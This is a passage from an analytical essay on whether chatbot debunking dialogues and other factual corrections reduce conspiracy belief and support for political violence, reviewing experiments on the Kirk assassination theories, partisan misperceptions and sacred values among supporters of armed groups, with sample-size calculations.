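Both follow-ups covered later events, and neither includes results on whether people still doubted the original theory. Two months after the Butler shooting, police charged a second man with trying to assassinate Trump. Of the believers in the first experiment, 270 answered a survey about this new attempt. Those who had received the debunking dialogue had about half the comparison group's odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48, 0.29 to 0.78). Halving the odds reduces the probability by less than half. If 60 per cent of the comparison group had thought so, for example, the figure in the dialogue group would have been about 42 per cent.

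The preregistered Kirk follow-up was larger, and its results were less encouraging. About a month after the dialogues, 872 believers answered questions about an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. The debunking dialogue made almost no difference to conspiracy beliefs about this attack (−0.5 points, −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in general conspiracy claims, such as that small secret groups control world politics, was 3.3 points lower in the dialogue group (0.1 to 6.6). But that difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

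The persistence coefficients were 0.12 for the church attack and 0.19 for the general claims, but these are correlations, not effects of the dialogue. The follow-up was also so small that, by the researchers' calculation, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real fall of 2.5 points in the general beliefs. The carry-over is therefore possible but unproven, and the better-planned of the two tests supports it less.

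### The violence questions in the Kirk experiment

After the dialogue, participants in the Kirk experiment answered four questions on scales from 0 to 100. Costello and colleagues adapted them from an earlier experiment that corrected people's mistaken beliefs about their political opponents. The questions concerned people who shared the participant's party:

- whether violence is justified to advance their political goals these days
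- whether violence is justified if the other party wins the next presidential election
- whether it is ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders
- whether it is ever acceptable to harass an ordinary supporter of the other party online so that the person feels frightened

The researchers asked about support for violence because belief in a plot behind a political assassination could plausibly raise it. Average support was 12.1 after the debunking dialogue, 9.9 after the fact sheet and 12.0 after the chat about pets. No comparison with the dialogue was close to significant (all p-values above 0.30). Costello and colleagues suggest a floor effect, since support was already low in the control group.

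How much this null result rules out depends on how widely the answers varied. The researchers report neither a standard deviation nor a confidence interval for the violence scale, but their other figures set rough limits on the standard deviation. It must be at least about 19, because otherwise the gap of about 2.2 points between the dialogue and fact-sheet groups, with 530 and 255 people, would have given a p-value below 0.30. It also cannot be much above 32, the maximum for a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 12. A standard deviation of 20 is therefore a reasonable assumption, though a favourable one, because a larger value would make the experiment less precise.

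On that assumption, the difference between the dialogue and the chat about pets was 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 2.9 to a rise of about 3.1. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence against a large immediate effect on average support for violence, but it cannot distinguish a small reduction from none.

A small reduction is also all that one should expect. Suppose that the dialogue affects support for violence only by lowering belief in the plot. The expected change is then the fall in belief multiplied by the amount of support that each point of belief carries. Belief fell by 7.5 points. If each point carries 0.1 points of support, an assumed value, then support should fall by

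7.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 points.

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual significance level, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d².

Detecting a difference of 0.75 points, with a standard deviation of 20, would take about 11,150 people per group. The Kirk experiment had groups of 530 and 257, enough to detect a difference of about 4.3 points with the same reliability. The table shows how much the required sample size depends on the assumptions.

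| Support carried by each point of belief | Expected fall in support | People per group, SD of 20 | People per group, SD of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 44,600 | 100,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 11,150 | 25,100 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2,800 | 6,300 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 700 | 1,600 |

Only the effect in the last row is close to the smallest the Kirk experiment could have detected. The published effect sizes imply that ratings of people's own accounts had a standard deviation of about 20. If the violence scale had the same standard deviation, the numbers in the first column are also correlations. A correlation of 0.4 between believing one theory about Kirk's death and supporting violence would be surprisingly strong, so the experiment would probably have found no effect even if debunking does reduce support for violence.

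### The floor and the people above it

The floor effect is a good explanation for part of the null result, but with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of at least 19, some people must have been far above the average. The researchers do not report the distribution, but one that would roughly fit is 70 per cent of people answering 0 and the other 30 per cent averaging 40. In that case, the 30 per cent could still have given lower answers, and they are the people whose support for violence would be worth reducing.

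If the whole average fall of 0.75 points came from that 30 per cent, their support would fall by 2.5 points. If the standard deviation is again 20, a study that recruited only such people would need about 1,000 per group instead of 11,150. Researchers would have to ask about violence before the dialogue to find them. The Kirk experiment measured support only afterwards, so it could not show who had started with high support or how any individual had changed. A first rating would also increase precision, cutting the required sample by about half if it correlated at 0.7 with the second.

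Another problem is that the questions about violence and the conspiracy theories often concerned different enemies. A Republican who thought that Israel had killed Kirk, or that the FBI was hiding something, had no obvious reason to want violence against Democrats. In such cases, debunking the theory would not change the answers, even if believing in a plot does increase hostility towards the supposed plotters.

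For some people, the dialogue could even increase support for violence. The model's instructions included the Utah governor's statement that the suspect held a leftist ideology and a warning that the suspect's ideology remained uncertain. A Republican who gave up a theory about Mossad and accepted the governor's account might become angrier at the left, while a Democrat who gave up the idea that Republicans had staged the killing might become less angry at the right. These changes could cancel out in an average. No direct evidence shows that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to report violence results separately by the group each theory accuses, which Costello and colleagues do not do.

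Participants also answered the violence questions only a few minutes after the conversation, which made a change less likely. The published follow-up results do not include these questions, so a delayed effect remains untested. The experiment also did not measure participants' behavior.

### Conspiracy belief and violent intentions

The calculation above requires an estimate of how strongly belief is linked to violence, which usually comes from surveys. In *Conspiracy Beliefs and Violent Extremist Intentions*, Rottweiler and Gill (2020) surveyed about 1,500 people in Germany. Those with a stronger conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to see secret plots behind events, reported stronger violent extremist intentions, such as willingness to support or take part in violence for a group's cause.

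The link between conspiracy mentality and violent intentions was stronger among people with low self-control, with weak moral commitment to obeying the law, and with high confidence in their own ability to act. This makes sense if believing in a plot gives people a reason to act but other traits determine whether they would act violently.

A survey taken at one time cannot establish that conspiracy belief causes violent intentions. People who already want to fight may adopt a conspiracy theory because it justifies them, as the second prediction in the opening section supposes. Humiliation, isolation or general distrust might also produce both. In either case, debunking could leave the intention unchanged even if the correlation is strong. The link is stronger among people with certain traits, but this does not establish causation either, because a person with little self-control may be quicker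 both to accept a theory and to endorse violence.

In some cases, belief very probably contributed to violence. In 2020, according to New Atlas, there were scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment after people claimed that 5G masts were spreading the coronavirus. It is hard to see why anyone would have chosen those targets without the theory. But a belief can determine the target without creating the wish to destroy something, and some of the arsonists might have found another target if someone had talked them out of the theory.

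Even if conspiracy mentality increases support for violence, the effect of debunking can't be inferred directly from that link, because Rottweiler and Gill measured a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, while the Kirk dialogues argued against a specific theory. General conspiracy beliefs were at most 3.3 points lower a month after the dialogues. If support for violence depends on those general beliefs, and falls by the same 0.1 points for each point they fall, the expected reduction is only 0.33 points, which would take about 57,000 people per group to detect.

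Differences between people make the outlook somewhat better. An average of 0.1 could come from 0.4 in a quarter of the population and zero in the rest. For that quarter, a fall of 7.5 points in belief would mean a fall of 3 points in support for violence, and about 700 people per group would be enough to detect that. Researchers could look for these people by measuring self-control and attitudes to the law before the dialogue, and by stating in advance that the effect should appear only in those with low scores on both. They would also need to check that the dialogue lowers belief in these people as much as in others, which existing experiments have not established.

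Election denial would suit a test of whether lowering conspiracy belief also lowers support for violence better than the Kirk theories would. Election deniers accuse the other party of stealing power, and the violence questions concern that same party and losing the next election. Hopkins and colleagues studied election deniers but did not report on violence, while the Kirk experiment measured support for violence among people whose theories often blamed someone other than the opposing party. But the election dialogues lowered belief by only about 4 points. Even if support for violence fell by 0.4 points for each point of belief, the expected fall would be 1.6 points, and a test would need about 2,450 people per group to detect it.

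## When corrected facts change political attitudes and support for violence

The sample sizes calculated for the Kirk experiment depended on a guess about how much support for violence falls when belief in a plot falls by one point. No study of debunking dialogues has measured this. But researchers have corrected other political beliefs, mostly without chatbots, and then asked about attitudes that might depend on them. In some of these experiments the attitude changed along with the belief, while in others people accepted the correction and kept the attitude.

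### Trump supporters who accepted a fact-check

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested whether people who accept a correction of a politician's claim also think less of the politician (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*). In his speech accepting the Republican nomination, Trump had described rising crime, although FBI figures showed a long decline. Some participants read a news article about the speech, and others read the same article with the FBI figures added. Two further versions included both the figures and a rejection of them by Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman, who in one version also said the FBI was not to be trusted.

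Trump supporters in a sample from the polling firm Morning Consult rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, averaging 4.17 after the uncorrected article and 3.31 after the corrected one. With Manafort's replies, the averages were 3.62 and 3.65, so the correction still worked when a senior figure on their side disputed it. These supporters also rated the corrected article as less fair and federal crime statistics as less accurate, so people can evidently learn from figures they say they distrust.

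Their opinion of Trump did not change significantly. The estimated effect of the plain fact-check was a fall of 0.10 points on a five-point scale in one sample and 0.21 in the other. The margins of error include a fall of nearly half a point, so a small effect remains possible.

Nyhan and colleagues ran another experiment on the night of the first presidential debate, in which Trump said that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half of the participants then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Trump supporters who read this lowered their estimate of unemployment by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later they were slightly less likely to say Trump had won the debate, but they liked him about as much as before and were just as likely to vote for him.

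A correction like this could have hurt Trump by making him look dishonest, or by removing a reason to want a president who promised to be tough on crime. Neither seems to have mattered much to his supporters, who probably had many other reasons to support him. The correction also changed the belief only partly, since the average Trump supporter was still above the middle of the scale. A larger change in belief might have affected some votes, but Szewach, Reifler and Oscarsson conclude in *Is Resistance Futile?* that there is still limited evidence that more accurate beliefs change preferences or behaviour.

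### Correcting beliefs about the other side's support for violence

The strongest evidence that a correction can change an attitude comes from Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*. They asked Democrats and Republicans how much they supported political violence and how much they thought the other party did. Both sides overestimated the other party's support, by 245 to 442 per cent.

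In two experiments, Mernyk and colleagues showed randomly chosen participants the other party's real answers next to the participants' guesses, then asked participants for their own views. The control groups received no new information. The researchers report that the correction lowered support for violence by 34 per cent in one experiment and willingness to engage in it by 44 per cent in the other. About a month later, willingness was still lower among those who had seen the correction.

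The corrected belief was itself a reason for violence. A Democrat who thinks that Republicans are ready to attack has a reason to be ready too. Adherents of the "Great Replacement" theory use the same argument from self-defence. When the Democrat learns that nearly all Republicans reject violence, the argument no longer holds, even if the Democrat likes Republicans no better than before. The correction had no effect on how people felt about the other party. People who had been most mistaken changed most, as one would expect if the mistake was sustaining the attitude. *Positive beliefs about cross-partisan empathy can strengthen Americans’ support for democracy* (Santos, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) describes similar reasoning about democratic rules, which people are more willing to abandon when they think their opponents already have.

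Participants may instead have adjusted their answers towards the low number they saw just before answering the same kind of question. The follow-up makes this less likely, because few people would remember the number a month later. Participants may also have learned that hardly anyone approves of violence and not wanted to be the exception. If so, their own party's views should matter at least as much as the other party's. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes work by You and Lee, who found that people exaggerate how much their own side wants them to hate the other, and that correcting this reduces hostility. But their evidence on violence comes from correlations in existing data.

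The effect may also be unreliable. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when paired with competing information that either challenged the correction or told a conflicting story. This challenge came from within the original team, as Druckman had worked on the first experiments with Mernyk. The finding is a serious problem for work with extremists, since their movements supply competing information every day.

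*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reports a meta-analysis of 67 statistical tests from 12 studies, which found only weak evidence that such corrections work. In new preregistered experiments on 2,846 people, changing what Americans believed about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices had no consistent effect on animosity, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers also showed some people false figures that made the other party look worse. These people changed their beliefs about the other party, but did not become more hostile or more willing to accept violence.

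These new experiments do not directly contradict Mernyk and colleagues, because none of the three corrected beliefs was about the other party's support for violence. But if the same logic applied, people who learned that the other party respected democratic rules more than they had thought should have become more attached to those rules themselves, and they did not consistently do so.

Related corrections have worked on people outside the usual American survey samples. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* reports that Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it. This is a harder case than American party politics because the two groups have a history of killing each other. In *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices*, Druckman,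 Kang and colleagues (2023) found that a similar correction lowered support for undemocratic practices among 531 state legislators, so the effect also occurs in people who know politics well.

### Twenty-five treatments compared

In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, academics and activists submitted 252 ideas for improving Americans' political attitudes. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and their colleagues tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans and reported the results in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They measured each outcome from 0 to 100, which allows a comparison on one scale.

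| Outcome | Average in the control group | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Most effective treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animosity towards the other party | 68.1 | 23 | 10.5 | Video of people with opposing views making friends |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 | 5.8 | Correction of beliefs about the other party's support for such practices |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 | 2.8 | Video in which people learn that the other party is less extreme than they thought |

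Animosity was much easier to reduce than support for violence. A text telling people that they belonged to an "exhausted majority" tired of polarization was the second most effective treatment at reducing animosity, but one of the least effective on support for violence. Another treatment, which showed scenes of countries where democracy had collapsed, ranked second at reducing support for undemocratic practices and last on support for violence. Voelkel and colleagues conclude from the pattern of effects that support for violence is clearly distinct from dislike of the other party. This is one more reason not to read the warmer feelings towards Jews in the antisemitism experiment as a sign of reduced support for violence.

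Two of the most effective treatments for reducing support for violence corrected false beliefs about the other party. The video about extremism covered immigration and how far each side dehumanises the other, and the second treatment gave the real level of support for undemocratic actions. Two more relied on political leaders. In a campaign advertisement, both candidates for governor of Utah promised to accept the election result. An article quoted a leader of the participant's own party rejecting violence and reported that more than 90 per cent of the party agreed. Statements by leaders can therefore reduce support for violence without refuting any claim about an enemy.

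Relevant facts did not always reduce support for violence. One article argued that nonviolent protest has historically achieved more than violent protest. This should have reduced support among people who favour violence because they think it works, but the article ranked in the bottom third of treatments at doing so overall. Most supporters may have had other reasons for favouring violence, or the article may not have convinced them.

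Some of the treatments that seemed to fail may have had small effects, because each treatment group had roughly 1,000 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about 2 points. The largest of the 25 estimates, 2.8 points, is likely to be somewhat too high, but it is still about a quarter of the control group's average. Mernyk and colleagues' reduction of 34 per cent would be 3.7 points on this scale, more than any of the 25 treatments achieved.

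### Chatbots that contradicted party stereotypes

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used AI conversations to change how people saw the parties. In September 2025, 1,983 American adults chose a political issue and wrote their position on it. They exchanged up to four messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a member of either their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues expected the strongest effects when the chatbot broke the stereotype by disagreeing as a fellow party member or agreeing as an opponent.

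The comparison group talked to an agreeing member of their own party. People whose supposed opponent agreed with them placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position than this group did (8.9 to 13.7). The gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties was also 5.3 points smaller (3.6 to 7.0), mainly because they warmed to the other side. When a supposed member of their own party disagreed with them, people had a gap 3.1 points smaller than the comparison group's (1.5 to 4.8), mainly because they cooled towards their own side. Every group had a political conversation, so part of these differences could come from the comparison group becoming more polarized.

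Participants kept their own positions on the issue, and their support for partisan violence and anti-democratic practices did not fall. Kim and colleagues suggest a possible floor effect, as in the Kirk experiment, since answers to both sets of questions rarely exceeded 20 out of 100.

The experiment was also too small to detect an effect the size of the megastudy's. If answers varied as much as they did there (a standard deviation of 20.3), detecting a fall of 2.8 points would take about 820 people per group, and Kim and colleagues had about 500. Their null result is therefore weak evidence against a small effect, but it does show that people can see the other party quite differently without a large change in their support for violence.

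At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered a follow-up survey, and most of the effects had disappeared. But people whose supposed fellow party member had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own position than the comparison group did (1.9 to 5.8). People's doubts about how much they share with their own side may last longer than warmth towards opponents, which could be useful with members of a movement that demands agreement. However, this was one lasting result among many outcomes, and average warmth towards the party had recovered.

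People also found these conversations less satisfying than agreement and trusted AI less afterwards. Debunking works less well on people who distrust AI, so a chatbot that impersonates a dissenting member could make a later factual conversation less effective.

### When the false claim is the operative reason

These results suggest that correcting a false claim changes an attitude when the claim is the person's operative reason for it, meaning that the attitude would be weaker if the person did not believe the claim. An operative reason may differ from the reason a person gives. For example, a man may say he supports violence because an election was stolen, even though he wanted to fight long before the vote.

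Correcting a factual claim changes a person's attitude only if the person believes the claim, the correction weakens that belief, and the attitude depends on it. The effect also depends heavily on whether other reasons can replace the claim. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident of each of three claims: that elites are deliberately attacking his group, that peaceful remedies have failed, and that the other party is about to use violence. A dialogue lowers his confidence in the first to 60 per cent. If the claims are independent, his confidence that violence is justified changes as follows.

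| What he thinks would justify violence | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deliberate attack | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| All three claims together | 51% | 38% | 13 |
| Any one of the three claims | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |

The dialogue reduced belief in the attack equally in all three cases. In the last case, his conclusion barely changed because he still had two other reasons, each sufficient by itself. The numbers are invented and nobody reasons this neatly, but the example shows why a large fall in belief can have almost no effect on an attitude.

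The condition fits most of the experiments, with one clear exception.

| Corrected belief | Attitude measured | Likely reason for the attitude? | Change in the attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and jobs (Nyhan and colleagues) | Opinion of Trump | One of many | None detected |
| Other party's support for violence (Mernyk and colleagues) | Own support for violence | Yes | Fell, and willingness was still lower a month later |
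| Other party's support for undemocratic practices (Voelkel and colleagues) | Own support for such practices | Yes | Fell |
| Other party's support for undemocratic practices (*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective*) | Own support for such practices | Yes | No consistent change |
| Other party's position on an issue (Kim and colleagues) | Own support for violence | Probably not | None detected |

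The same type of correction worked in the megastudy but failed in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective*. The megastudy was more than ten times as large, so the smaller experiments could have missed a modest effect, and the exact wording of the corrections may have mattered. But exaggerated perceptions of the other side may also lead fewer people to support violence than Mernyk and colleagues suppose. They call these perceptions "a major cause" of support for violence, which is too strong given that the effect disappears in some studies.

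The null results for violence are also weaker evidence for the condition than the table might suggest. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had little support for violence to begin with, so it would probably not have changed visibly whether or not the condition is true. The fact-check experiments are better evidence in this respect, because Trump's supporters liked him at the start and could have come to like him much less.

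The condition also becomes circular if researchers wait until they see the attitude change to decide that a reason was operative, because then no result can count against it. They need to identify the reason beforehand. Mernyk and colleagues partly did so by measuring how mistaken people were before correcting them, although a large mistake doesn't prove that the attitude depends on it.

### What general-population samples leave out

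Most participants in the experiments on partisan violence rejected it, although the share depends on how the question is worded. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey experiment from 2026, about 19 per cent of Americans justified political violence, and more did so when the target was the other party. In any such survey, some people also report high support only because they misread the question or clicked carelessly, so they have no real support for an argument to reduce.

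People in a general sample who support violence probably do so for different reasons than members of an extremist movement. An ordinary Democrat may accept violence in principle because of one mistaken belief about Republicans that a single number can correct. Someone in a movement has heard several justifications from people he trusts, and may need only one of them to keep supporting violence. He may also have a reason that is not a factual claim, such as loyalty to a friend who is already fighting.

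Mernyk and colleagues' correction also had the advantage that the truth was reassuring. Most partisans reject violence, so an honest survey result could calm people. The truth is less reassuring for a sympathiser when members of the other group have attacked his own. A chatbot could still tell him truthfully that most of the other group opposes such attacks, but not that he has nothing to fear.

A more direct test would recruit people who score well above the minimum on support for violence. Researchers would ask each person why violence is justified and which claim, if false, would change their mind. They would then randomly assign each person a dialogue debunking either that claim or another false claim that the person believes just as strongly but does not connect with violence. If corrections reduce support for violence only when they address a person's actual reason for it, both dialogues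 should lower belief by about the same amount, but only the first should lower support for violence. If both lowered support equally, the conversation itself would be the more likely cause. If neither lowered support, the stated reason was probably a justification for an existing attachment, or the person had other reasons ready.

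## Supporters of armed groups and values they will not trade

Scott Atran, Jeremy Ginges and their colleagues have worked for about two decades in places including the West Bank, Gaza, Iraq and Spain. Many of the people they study support armed groups, unlike most participants in the experiments so far. The researchers changed the terms of a peace deal, the way strangers treated a person, or what the person thought his community believed, then asked about anger, violence and willingness to fight. Their experiments did not use a language model or try to refute a false claim.

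### Peace deals with a benefit added

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Everyone opposed the compromises in these deals, but some said their side must never accept them, however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists, for whom the issue was a sacred value. Moral absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

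A random third of each sample considered a basic deal. Another third considered the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest considered the basic deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each survey contained two sets of deals, and the table shows one set from each survey.

| | Settlers | Refugees | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
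| Added benefit | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |
| Added concession | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

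The concessions were meant to make the other side give up something sacred without benefiting participants in any practical way. The settlers' basic deal, for example, already stated that Israel would not absorb any refugees.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Absolutist settlers reacted this way even to a version that offered no money, only a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, so seeing the money as a bribe does not fully explain the reaction.

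The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that students would feel intense anger and disgust at the deal, and the odds that refugees would feel "joy" at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to a quarter. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would bring peace, so greater optimism doesn't seem to explain the change.

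These large effects are weaker evidence about violence than they first appear. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant effect in the predicted direction, yet the effect of the concession on settlers' average support for violence still fell just short of significance (p of about 0.06). Settlers and refugees were also predicting how much their own people would support violent opposition, not reporting what they would do themselves.

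Researchers also disagree about how sacred such values are. Some call them "pseudosacred" because people in earlier laboratory experiments, mostly American students, gave them up fairly easily. On this view, a refusal to trade at any price may be partly a bargaining position. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, replies that people in real conflicts have fought, died and sacrificed their families for such values. These sacrifices are good evidence that some people mean their refusal, but not that everyone who answers "never" in a survey does.

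Most people in a conflict may also be more flexible than its absolutists. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and found that both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals brought practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases. This is consistent with the 2007 results, because a deal can be popular overall even if it disgusts a committed minority.

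A debunking dialogue offers reasons rather than payment, so the backfire does not directly apply. The backfire is more relevant to a chatbot that tries to talk someone out of a cause by listing what he would gain, such as safety or a job. That approach could make things worse with an absolutist.

The chatbot also cannot make a symbolic concession, because only the other side can do that. Atran describes asking Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, about a deal without a right of return. Abu Marzouk refused, and he became angry when Atran added American aid to the offer ("We do not sell ourselves for any amount"). But he called an Israeli apology for 1948 important "as a beginning", though not enough. Atran acknowledges that he may have been posturing. Still, such an apology clearly matters because of who makes it, so a chatbot could truthfully report that Israel had apologised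 but could not make a meaningful apology itself.

### Duties and predictions

Facts cannot refute a duty such as "we must never give up this land" because it is not a prediction. They can refute the prediction that fighting will save the land, but that reduces support for fighting only if people support it because they expect it to work.

According to a research summary published by Library of Social Science (2016), some settlers' decisions about picketing or blocking streets to save their homes fitted models of rational choice. But their willingness to protest violently depended only on how morally right they thought violence was, not on how effective they thought it would be. This might help explain why the article on nonviolent protest did little to reduce support for violence in the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues. However, the evidence from the settlers is correlational, and people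 who have already decided that violence is right may give little thought to whether it works.

A duty can still depend on factual claims about when it applies. In the "Great Replacement" theory, for example, the supposed right of self-defence depends on the claim that white populations are being deliberately replaced. The sacred-value experiments did not test whether disputing such claims weakens the commitment.

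Atran is more pessimistic and suggests that logical argument and empirical evidence are "largely irrelevant" to changing the minds of true believers. He bases this on research by Pretus and her co-authors (2023), who found that far-right partisans did not respond to fact-checks or reminders about accuracy, and that they shared more misinformation when it concerned their sacred values. But that research measured what people would share, and a person may share a claim he doubts to show loyalty. Pretus told PsyPost that partisan motives drive the sharing. Fact-checks also do not usually address a person's own reasons for a belief, whereas the dialogues of Costello and colleagues did. Atran's conclusion therefore seems too strong for factual beliefs, although it may be right about the values behind them.

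His own fieldwork in Iraq shows that people can turn against a movement but keep its ideals. Most Sunni Arabs living in camps for displaced people after the Islamic State's defeat in Mosul had at first welcomed the group but had come to see its rule as brutal, corrupt and hypocritical. They still wanted Islamic law in a caliphate that crossed national borders. If years of direct experience did not change that aim, a chatbot reciting the group's crimes would be unlikely to.

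### A ball game with strangers

People who are excluded by others may become harder to move on values they would still trade. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) tested this, starting with a survey of 535 young men from the Moroccan community in and around Barcelona. Half of them, 267, said they would join violent protests, give money to or join a militant group, or fight and die to defend values that jihadist groups promote. Of these, 38 agreed to a brain scan.

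The 38 men were 19 years old on average. Despite how they were selected, their average endorsement of militant jihadism was only 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint. They are better described as people with some extremist sympathy than as committed supporters of an armed group.

For each man, the researchers chose six sacred values and six that he was willing to trade for benefits such as better economic conditions for his community. The values considered included a ban on caricatures of Muhammad and strict Islamic law in all Muslim countries. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for each value, again from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 4.7 for sacred values and 3.3 for the others.

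They then played Cyberball, an online game of catch, for about two minutes with three computer-controlled players who had Spanish names and faces. Half of the men received the ball a third of the time, while the excluded half received it twice in 30 throws.

Compared with the included men, the excluded men afterwards became more willing to fight and die for their non-sacred values relative to their sacred ones (p = 0.019). Their ratings for sacred values did not rise similarly, even though the scale left room for an increase.

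Pretus and colleagues say that exclusion had a partial "sacralization effect", and Atran later wrote simply that it led to sacralization. The most direct test does not support this. When the researchers again offered benefits in exchange for the six non-sacred values, the excluded men now refused to trade an average of 1.54 of them and the included men 1.25. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.60), and only 27 men gave usable answers. About a fifth of the included men's tradeable values also became "sacred" within one session, so the classification is somewhat unreliable. The experiment supports the narrower claim that exclusion made these men say they were readier to fight for values they might still trade.

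For debunking, this suggests that how outsiders treat a person may matter most before his values have become sacred. A sympathiser who feels dismissed by a chatbot might react as these men did to the ball game, although nobody has shown that rejection by a chatbot has this effect. The results give less reason to hope that a friendly chatbot would help, because men included in the game did not become less willing to fight. But two minutes of catch is a weak test of that, since programmes that rebuild belonging take months or years.

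### Lower ratings from their own community

The other Barcelona experiment involved men with much stronger views. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, did fieldwork among Pakistani immigrants and surveyed 146 men. Of these, 45 agreed with jihadism, approved of violence against civilians and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. Thirty of the 45 took part in the experiment, and all 30 supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the armed group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

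The men rated their willingness to fight and die for six sacred and six non-sacred values, averaging 6.6 out of 7 for the sacred values and 3.8 for the others. The researchers then showed each man his own ratings beside invented ones, which they presented as the average opinion of the Pakistani community in Barcelona. The invented ratings agreed with his for some values and were two points lower for others.

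When the men rated the values again after the scan, their willingness to fight had moved towards the lower ratings (p = 0.008). The researchers found no sign that the shift was smaller for sacred values, though 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The men also reported more outrage when the community seemed unwilling to fight for a sacred value than for a non-sacred one, so they could be angry at the community's supposed view and still move towards it.

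This can be reconciled with *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013), which found that Palestinians who held sacred values were less open to social influence. That study concerned the values themselves, whereas Hamid and colleagues tried to change what the men would do for their values. Hamid and colleagues had counted a value as sacred only if a man's position on it resisted social influence. When they reached 18 of the men six months later, almost all the values that had been sacred still were. A person can apparently keep a value and become less willing to kill or die for it.

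Some of the shift in ratings for non-sacred values may be the same drift from high first ratings that appeared in the 2024 control group. The researchers could not show a man a community rating two points below his own if he had rated a value 1 or 2, so the values paired with lower community ratings would have started higher on average than those where the community agreed. This matters less for sacred values, nearly all of which started near the top. The men also gave their second ratings in the same session, so there is no evidence that the change in willingness lasted. The ratings measured stated willingness, not conduct.

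### Disputed evidence from the brain scans

Hamid and colleagues found that when the men rated sacred values, they showed less activity in brain areas that earlier research had linked to weighing costs and benefits, including the inferior frontal gyrus. They conclude that the men were following moral rules rather than calculating, and that the scans appear to rule out posturing. Pretus and colleagues found the opposite in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which was more active for sacred values. They still reached a similar conclusion about moral rules, because they interpret this activity as the brain retrieving a rule.

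The tasks and samples differed, so both findings could be correct. But if both more and less activity in a region can support the same conclusion, the scans add little to what the men said. A man who has repeated a slogan many times could also answer quickly and with little deliberation, whether or not he would act on it. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, adds that researchers selected these samples for their extremity, which limits who the results apply to. The ratings are more useful evidence about dialogue, though they have limits too.

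### Facts about one's own group

A survey can measure what Barcelona's Pakistanis think about fighting, and a chatbot can report the result. Factual evidence can therefore also be a form of social influence, because someone may be swayed by learning what his own community thinks. Mernyk and colleagues corrected beliefs about opponents, whereas this information concerns the people whose respect a supporter may want.

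The standing of those people may matter more than the number itself. Hamid and colleagues always attributed the ratings to the men's own community, so they cannot separate the effect of the source from the effect of the number. The men might have moved just as far towards a low number attributed to the Spanish public, because it was the last one they saw. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same rating and randomly varying whether they attributed it to the men's community, the Spanish public or members of the armed group. If the rating had an effect only when it was attributed to the men's own side, that would suggest the effect depends on the source's standing.

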